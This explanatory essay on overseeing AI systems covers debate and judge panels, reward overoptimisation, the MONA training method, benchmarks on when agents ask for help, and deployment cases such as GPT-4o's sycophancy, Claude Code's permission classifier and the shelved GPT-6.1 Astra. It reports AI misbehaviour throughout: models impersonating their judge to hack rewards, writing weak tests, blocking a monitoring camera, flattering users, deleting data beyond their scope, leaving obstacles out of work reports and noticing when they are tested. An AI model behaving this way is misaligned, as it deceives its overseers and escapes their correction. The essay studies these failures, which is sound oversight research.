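More judges help if their errors are independent. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, individuals were right about 61% of the time after a debate. If three such people made independent errors, their majority would be right about 67% of the time. Majority votes in the experiment were right 62.5% of the time, which suggests that many errors were shared, although the groups varied in size. Weighting the votes by confidence raised accuracy to 65%. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before people talked to each other and 62% afterwards.

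AI models on a panel often make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models on deciding whether an answer is correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time. Three judges as accurate as the best one would have reached about 97% if their errors had been independent. The strongest models shared most of their mistakes, so the panel cost three times as much as a single judge but was barely more accurate.

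Discussion can even favour the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 true or false beliefs and let them deliberate in groups of three. A copy that alone held the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while one that alone held a wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. In groups of different models, the pattern reversed. Groups of seven judges from five different models also gained six points in accuracy from deliberating, whereas seven copies of the same model gained nothing. Different models are less likely to make the same mistakes, though in this test the researchers supplied the beliefs in the prompts.

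### Ratings that rise without correctness

All these judges assessed answers from systems that had not been trained to please them. Wen and colleagues studied the effects of such training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained language models on human feedback for reading comprehension and programming, then gave people only a few minutes to evaluate each answer. The models became better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for reading comprehension and 18% for programming.

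Most such training uses a learned reward model in place of the human raters, which adds errors of its own. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured these errors in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of the human and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models while tracking its score under the large one.

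The small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that it followed simple curves. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the change in the large model's score is roughly:

- *d*(α − β*d*) when the system picks the best of *N* answers, and
- *d*(α − β log *d*) under reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects how useful the small model is at first, and β how quickly its errors outweigh that usefulness. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-*N* selection, the true score peaks at *d* = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. At *d* = 4, or about 24 million answers, the whole gain has disappeared. The peak's position depends on the reward model, and developers can find it only if they can measure true quality some other way. The experiment treats the large model as correct by definition,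 so it leaves out the human rater's mistakes.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured a similar rise and fall with a current language model as the judge. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its final answer correct. The judge had no answer key, but the researchers used one to track the trained model's true accuracy.

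Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of its answers 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Each reward was the average of eight verdicts, so the model was evidently exploiting the judge's systematic errors rather than its random ones.

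Kenton and colleagues then also trained the same model as a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability is the more important benefit, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

The critic found ways to exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words prevented this, but also left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will produce debaters that exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

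In a separate test, they used the true answers to train the critic. It learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn to convince the judge of what it knew. A judge can therefore limit how well a debate works even when the critic is honest and well informed. The experiment used only mathematics, where the judge could in principle work out the answer. A persuasive falsehood may be much harder to expose when there is no definite answer to check.

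### Approving one step at a time

Another defence is to change what training rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later, so a system can learn to set up a trick many steps in advance. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a method that removes this incentive, called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). The overseer rates each step by how promising it looks for the long run, and training rewards the step for that rating alone, whatever happens afterwards. This is close to Christiano's approval-directed agents.

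They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so easy that faulty programs could pass them. MONA removed this incentive by not counting the program's later success towards the reward for the tests. In the second setting, a system could hide information in text for later use, and in the third, it could block a camera that was monitoring it. MONA prevented the multi-step trick in each case, even though the overseer could not detect it.

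At the water works, ordinary training might teach the assistant to silence an alarm because its later commands then get better ratings. Under MONA, the reward for silencing the alarm depends only on what the operator thinks of that step. MONA does not help if she wrongly approves of it. It stops the assistant from planning a series of steps to take advantage of her mistakes, but the assistant can still learn to exploit a systematic error in how she rates a single action. As with approval-directed agents, a step also gets little reward if she cannot foresee its benefit.

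### How the capability gap matters

Khan and colleagues found that stronger advisers made judges less accurate under consultancy, because judges agreed with the advisers more often even when the advisers were wrong. In debates, however, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.

A weaker judge may also need a longer debate. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to 50 words, and the system learned to exploit it sooner. When the first model could reply to the critic, accuracy rose almost to the level the stronger judge had reached with a single critique. The reply had made no difference with the stronger judge, similar to what Elasky and colleagues found with their rebuttals.

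Engels and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the gap directly in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). Language models of different strengths played four games in which one side oversees the other: a debate, a search for hidden flaws in code, the party game Mafia and a simulated conflict. They measured the gap in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings, where a player rated 400 points below their opponent can expect to score about 9%.

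At a gap of 400 points, the estimated chance that oversight would succeed was about 52% in debate, but only 9% to 14% in the other games. The rules of debate thus seem to help the weaker side more. Success became less likely in every game as the overseen system grew stronger. All the overseers were language models, and nobody knows how large the gap between people and future systems will be on this scale.

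## Experiments with systems that ask for help

A system that can hand decisions to a person can fail in two ways. It may act alone when it should have asked, or it may ask and get a wrong answer. Suppose the assistant at the water works meets a situation that it would get wrong by itself. If it fails to ask with probability *m*, and the operator answers wrongly with probability *w*, the chance of a bad decision is

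*m* + (1 − *m*)*w*

When the helper in an experiment is always right, *w* is zero and the experiment measures only *m*. Most of the experiments below come close to this, whereas the proofs about delegation make their strongest assumptions about *w*.

### A person who blocks dangerous moves

In an early experiment, a person watched every move, so the system did not have to decide when to ask for help. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, slowed down three Atari games so that the person could block any move about to cause a catastrophe and substitute a safe one. After about four and a half hours of this, the researchers trained a classifier, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The blocker then oversaw the game for another 12 to 24 hours.

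| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | With no oversight | With the person, then the blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | Over 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own barriers | Over 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Over 10,000 catastrophes, or 0.005 per frame | 0.0001 per frame |

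Penalties without blocking did not work as well. Systems that were penalized for each catastrophe but not blocked after the first few hours never stopped causing them. In Pong, this happened because the system kept forgetting what it had learned about the forbidden zone and had to re-enter the zone to relearn it.

Road Runner was harder because the system could gain by dying at the right moment. It then repeated the first level, where it could earn more points than on the second. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual ways of doing this. But after 16 million frames, the system learned to go to the top right corner of the screen and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues presume that the blocker failed because this position looks so different from others. The death rate rose almost to that of a system with no oversight. The system had learned to exploit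 a gap in the blocker, much as a system trained on approval learns to exploit a rater's mistakes.

Some of the fault also lay with the human decisions that the blocker had learned from. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its 20,000 training frames, then retrained it, and the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. This is a single comparison, so chance differences between training runs may have contributed. Still, the overseers' mistakes seem to have mattered a great deal, even though two of the researchers had done the overseeing themselves and they had chosen catastrophes that a person could easily see coming.

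Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time the method needs. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per frame, one frame in 166 was catastrophic, and the blocker needed about 120 catastrophic examples, which comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the system had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one frame in 100,000 was catastrophic, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Examples would also be slow to collect from an assistant that attempted disasters as rarely as the water works operator commits them.

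### Game agents that ask a mentor

The person would have much less work if the system asked only when it needed help. To do this, the system needs some signal that it can't handle a situation on its own. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested several signals in CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test levels. Without help, the system ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand wall. Its mentor was a second system trained on the test levels.

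The first group of signals consisted of five measures of the system's uncertainty about its next action, such as how low a probability it gave to its most likely action. Asking for help based on these measures did better than never asking, and none of the five was clearly better than the others. But the system mostly asked after it had reached the wall, when it had already passed the coin. A second group used an anomaly detector to look for screens, or internal representations of them, that were unlike those in training. These signals did somewhat better, but only about as well as asking at random moments. Random asking also beat all five uncertainty measures, probably because it brought in the mentor earlier in the level.

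For comparison, the researchers used the test levels themselves to train two ideal policies for deciding when to ask for help, which a real system could not do. Both policies did far better than any of the practical methods, and both beat the mentor playing alone. That exceeds the standard in Plaut and colleagues' theorems, which is the mentor's own performance.

The two ideal policies also suggest why the practical signals failed. One received the screen as input, and it asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other received only the original system's internal representation, and it asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it was not (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. The original system had apparently never learned to represent the coin, because running right had always been enough. Its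 uncertainty therefore could not reflect a change that involved only the coin.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. At each step, the system decided whether it or an expert should act, and each step by the expert carried a penalty. The system was trained without access to the expert. The researchers chose how readily it should ask for help by running trials with a weakened copy of the system as the novice and the system itself as the expert.

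No signal worked consistently. The most successful methods came first in only 3 of the 19 environments, and asking for help at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Measures of confidence in the next action beat the anomaly detector in 10 environments, although the detector had been slightly ahead in CoinRun.

The best methods often fell well short of an ideal policy that had trained with the expert in the test environments, especially in the video games and robot tasks. In 10 of the 19 environments, performance improved substantially when the researchers replaced the candidate rules for asking for help with ones from the ideal policy's training. Choosing better among the existing candidates usually helped little. Danesh and colleagues conclude that the practical rules are too simple, since most just compare one score with a threshold.

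### Missed and needless questions

Language models can phrase a question, but they also have to recognize when they need to ask one. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five pieces of essential information in each. A second language model, playing a human who knew the answers, supplied the missing information when a question matched one of these gaps and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

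| Model | Gaps missed, databases | Needless questions, databases | Gaps missed, programming | Needless questions, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 44.7% | 76.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 45.7% | 73.0% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.8% | 45.7% | 65.4% | 73.7% |

The simulated human was always right, so nearly all the lost performance came from asking poorly. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, but 39% when it had to ask for some of it. The share of needless questions may be somewhat overstated, because sensible questions counted as needless unless they were about the information deliberately left out.

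Many gaps become visible only once work is under way. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could just read the task. It also sometimes failed to act on problems it had noticed. In 45% of what the researchers classed as its alignment failures, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

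Training can improve how a model asks for help. A model with 32 billion parameters received a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a further reward for the share of gaps it found. After training, it missed fewer gaps and asked fewer needless questions, and training on database tasks also helped with programming. But training with a helper who is always right does not teach a model when to doubt an answer.

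Newer models also ask rarely. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users left some of their requirements unsaid, mostly in tasks that involved finding information. GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of these cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. The models asked 609 questions across the whole benchmark, of which only 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Some of the questions about stated requirements may have been useful, since users sometimes asked to review an action first. But compared with attempts at the same task without a question, attempts with one had better results for four models and worse results for five.

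When agents ask for help, they may ask late, as in CoinRun. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports on 100 sessions per model, using office tasks with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through the session for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

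Agents seem to have less trouble wording questions than recognizing when to ask them. Agents tested in *iPrefBench* (2026) phrased their questions well but often failed to see that they needed to ask one. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes earlier work in which agents tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them.

### Asking for permission

An agent may know everything it needs and still lack the user's permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with a proposed action such as deleting a file. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students labelled the same scenarios.

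The models chose to act in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the students would not have, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most of the students would have acted. The students agreed with one another only moderately, so these rates measure departures from one small group's opinion. Agreement with the students can also be misleading. Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule after seeing the scenarios, and it agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But the rule's decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important respect, such as whether the user could undo the action.

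All ten models asked less often when they had to do the task themselves than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of cases when judging, but asked in only 4.2% when it had the tools to act. The cause is unclear because the two tests differed in several ways, including whether the model saw a proposed action and whether the instructions mentioned permission. But a developer who tested only the models' judgments would have overestimated how often they check with the user when acting.

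The answers could also be incomplete without being wrong. Pochampally replied to 227 questions with the same plain yes. When the question only asked for permission, the model went ahead 97.5% of the time. But a yes did not settle 107 of the questions, which also offered an alternative, asked about timing or requested information. After questions about timing, the model went ahead only a third of the time.

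Written rules worked much better. Three of the models were 97% to 100% accurate at applying explicit policies about when to ask. The test cases were simple, but the results suggest that the town would do better to tell the assistant "always ask before changing the chlorine dose" than to rely on its sense of what needs approval.

### When the helper is wrong

Of these experiments, only the one with corrected labels in Road Runner compares a better helper with a worse one. Danesh and colleagues' software lets researchers set the experts' competence, but their own comparisons used experts trained or programmed to do well. They acknowledge that such experts may not reflect the variability and biases of human operators. Having so few comparisons between better and worse helpers is a serious gap in the evidence, because the theory depends most on the quality of the helper's answers.

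A helper's mistakes matter more as systems get better at asking for help when they need it. Suppose a helper answers wrongly 10% of the time. A system that fails to ask in 86% of the cases where it needs help gets 87.4% of those cases wrong, and the helper's mistakes account for 1.4 percentage points. A system that fails to ask in 5% of them gets 14.5% wrong, and the helper's mistakes account for 9.5 points, or about two-thirds of the total.

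*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested whether language models adjust their reliance on partners who make mistakes. In each of 324 scenarios, the model made three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a task, pay to check the partner's work or take over. The prompt stated the costs and the rules that determined the partner's performance, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each step. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios, and the other six models did so in 57% to 82%.

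The weaker models often ran needless tests. In 32 scenarios where no test was worth its cost, Gemini 3.8 Flash paid for one 26 times and Claude Sonnet 5 29 times. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 needless tests would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved the later decisions. The experiment shows that a model can handle an unreliable helper well when it knows the rules, but a real system would first have to find out how its helper goes wrong.

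*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested real people on difficult cases. Human raters checked facts where an AI system had low confidence in its own judgment, much as in delegation. Without extra assistance, individual raters were right 71.3% of the time when the AI's judgment was correct, but only 61.5% of the time when it was wrong and needed correcting. Showing them the evidence the AI gathered raised the first figure to 79.3% but had no significant effect on the second.

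RLIF, a robotics method, is designed to depend less on the quality of the person's corrections. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), it penalises the system whenever a person intervenes and does not assume that the person's correction is close to the best action. But the person still has to notice trouble at the right time.

Machine learning researchers also study fallible helpers under the name "learning to defer". A classifier learns which cases to pass to an expert, taking into account where the expert tends to make mistakes. This work addresses *w* directly, but usually for separate predictions, such as diagnoses from individual scans, where the expert's past answers can be compared with the truth. At the water works, by contrast, an operator's answer changes what happens next, and the assistant may ask about a situation with no past answers to learn from.

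## What deployed systems show

Experimenters can plant an error and count how often people catch it. In a deployed system, nobody chooses which errors occur or who encounters them, and often nobody knows the right answer. But the users are doing their own work, with their own reasons to be careful or to hurry, and there are enough of them to reveal habits that an experiment with a few hundred people could miss.

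### Flaws that models learn from programmers

Models learn to write code largely by predicting code that people have published, and published code contains security flaws. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early assistant that completes code as a programmer types. They wrote 89 scenarios in which a well-known kind of flaw could arise, such as pasting a visitor's text straight into a database command, which lets an attacker add commands of their own. Copilot wrote 1,689 programs for these scenarios, and about 40% were vulnerable. Pearce and colleagues suspected it was repeating mistakes common in open-source code.

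Because they chose scenarios that invite mistakes, the figure doesn't show how often Copilot's everyday suggestions were insecure, or whether programmers would have done any better. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan compared Copilot with programmers in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2022). They found places in real projects where a programmer had introduced a flaw that someone later fixed, and had Copilot write the same code. Copilot reproduced the flaw about 33% of the time and the fix about 25% of the time. This does not mean that Copilot was safer than people, because the researchers picked only cases where a programmer had made the mistake. Copilot may also have seen some of the files in training.

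Later models had the same problem. For *BaxBench* (2025), Vero, Mündler and colleagues had language models write the server side of web applications, then attacked the programs that worked. On average, they could exploit around half of these programs. By then developers were also training models on ratings and automatic tests, so copying may not explain all of these flaws. A program that pastes a visitor's text into a database command is insecure, but it will pass any test that only checks whether it works.

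Many of the flaws are probably systematic errors, because programmers in different places make the same ones and don't notice them while the program runs as intended. If so, favouring the most common human answer would not reliably remove them, and nor would quantilizing.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

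OpenAI considers the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen without any signal getting worse, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users score the frank reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If users' ratings have 20% of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.66 to 0.58. If they have 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.66 to 0.62, and training starts to favour flattery.

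OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may well enjoy a reply and later regret following it.

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, although they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the experts' impressions and released the update.

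The user trial was a weak check because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same ratings that the new signal had trained the model to improve. If people overrate flattery, they will do so in both training and the trial. The experts' opinions depended less on the training signal and turned out to be the better guide.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It would also treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when user metrics look good. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and give long-term satisfaction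 much more weight in how it uses feedback.

The episode is strong evidence that training can make a model worse in a way that its developer's tests miss and its users reward. The cause is less certain, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI reported no comparison with a version that lacked only the new signal. The explanation is plausible mainly because laboratory studies had already found that training on human feedback can make answers more convincing without making them more correct.

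### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can run commands and edit files on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked for permission first. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. When Claude Code proposes a plan for a whole task, however, users reject it 39% of the time.

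An approval rate can't show whether people are paying attention. Suppose the assistant at the water works asks for approval to run 1,000 commands, 30 of which are dangerous. An operator who refuses only those 30 has an approval rate of 97%, and so does one who refuses 30 harmless commands and approves all the dangerous ones. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but it suspects that many users approve them by reflex.

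The rate also excludes permission requests that users have turned off. As of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic ran an experiment to test whether people notice dangerous permission requests. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic classifier that has since replaced most permission requests blocked 89% of the same commands.

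| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

In this experiment, having the testers review the commands that the classifier missed would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 6 of those 116 commands, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16.

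People answered wrongly about 86% of the time here, whereas most benchmarks that test when agents ask for help give them a helper who is always right. The testers may have been less careful than developers are with their own files, since they were not working on real projects and knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, because it was about to make the classifier the default.

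### How experience changes supervision

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how supervision changes as people use Claude Code more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share is over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

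In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users stop checking each action in advance and instead step in when something goes wrong. Someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, so more frequent interruptions are consistent with less advance approval.

But the data would look similar if experienced users had become less attentive to danger. An agent that works without approval has more time to go wrong, which alone gives people more reasons to interrupt. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. And many interruptions have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). We can't tell from interruption counts whether experienced users catch more of the serious mistakes, because the counts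 don't include the mistakes they let pass.

People also seem to be less involved when the work is harder. Anthropic studied nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Only 0.8% of all actions, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, but the overall rates of human involvement don't show whether a person looked at those. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the actions, and privacy rules prevented researchers from checking the underlying data by hand.

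### When the agent stops by itself

Claude Code also stops to ask questions, though no rule requires it to. On the most complex tasks, it asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty.

The agent stops mostly for practical reasons. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of the stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results, and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. The software also issued its own permission requests, which may have made some approval questions from the agent unnecessary.

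Anthropic warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask needless questions. Usage data are particularly poor at revealing questions it should have asked but didn't, because nothing marks where it went ahead without asking. Benchmarks can count these omissions because their designers remove the information that the agent should ask for.

Some failures come to light only after the damage is done. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents took more initiative than the user intended. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server, and another tried to alter the structure of a live database. In another example adapted from the log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to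 someone else. The log shows that such failures happen, but it can't show how often.

### Replacing the person's answer

In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from it so that the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user decides instead.

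The design still depends on what the person has said, because the classifier has to infer what they agreed to. In an early test on 52 real actions that went beyond a user's wishes, it missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might ask an agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history to do it. The user agreed to the tidying, but the classifier would treat that as consent to the overwriting too.

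Anthropic also compared the two arrangements in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of those with the classifier. This agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm.

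Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice makes sense only if people review those changes better than the testers reviewed planted commands, which they might do if such requests are rare enough to stand out. The high rejection rate for plans is some evidence of this, although people reject plans for many reasons besides danger.

### A model that did not ask

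OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain said it had also not quite met the same bar in how it told users what work it had done.

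According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report, the model could carry on with a task without asking for permission, and in some cases it used external tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Jain said developers want an agent to push through obstacles but also to recognise when an obstacle is a limit it should respect, and that it was hard to balance the two.

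The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had done well on a test of this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it tries to go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. The trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a perfect score on one such test is a poor guide to how the next version will behave. Press accounts describe the kinds of behaviour OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra but not how common they were, so it is impossible to say how much worse the model was.

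To fix the problem, OpenAI planned to look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. A person or an automatic grader then has to judge when the model should have asked. A design that relies on people's answers once deployed would therefore also rely on judgments during training.

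Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after shelving the model. The company published its safety findings in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model and a companion model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good test results weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. The omissions matter for delegation even if the model always asks at the right time, because a person deciding whether an agent should continue needs to know what has gone wrong so far.
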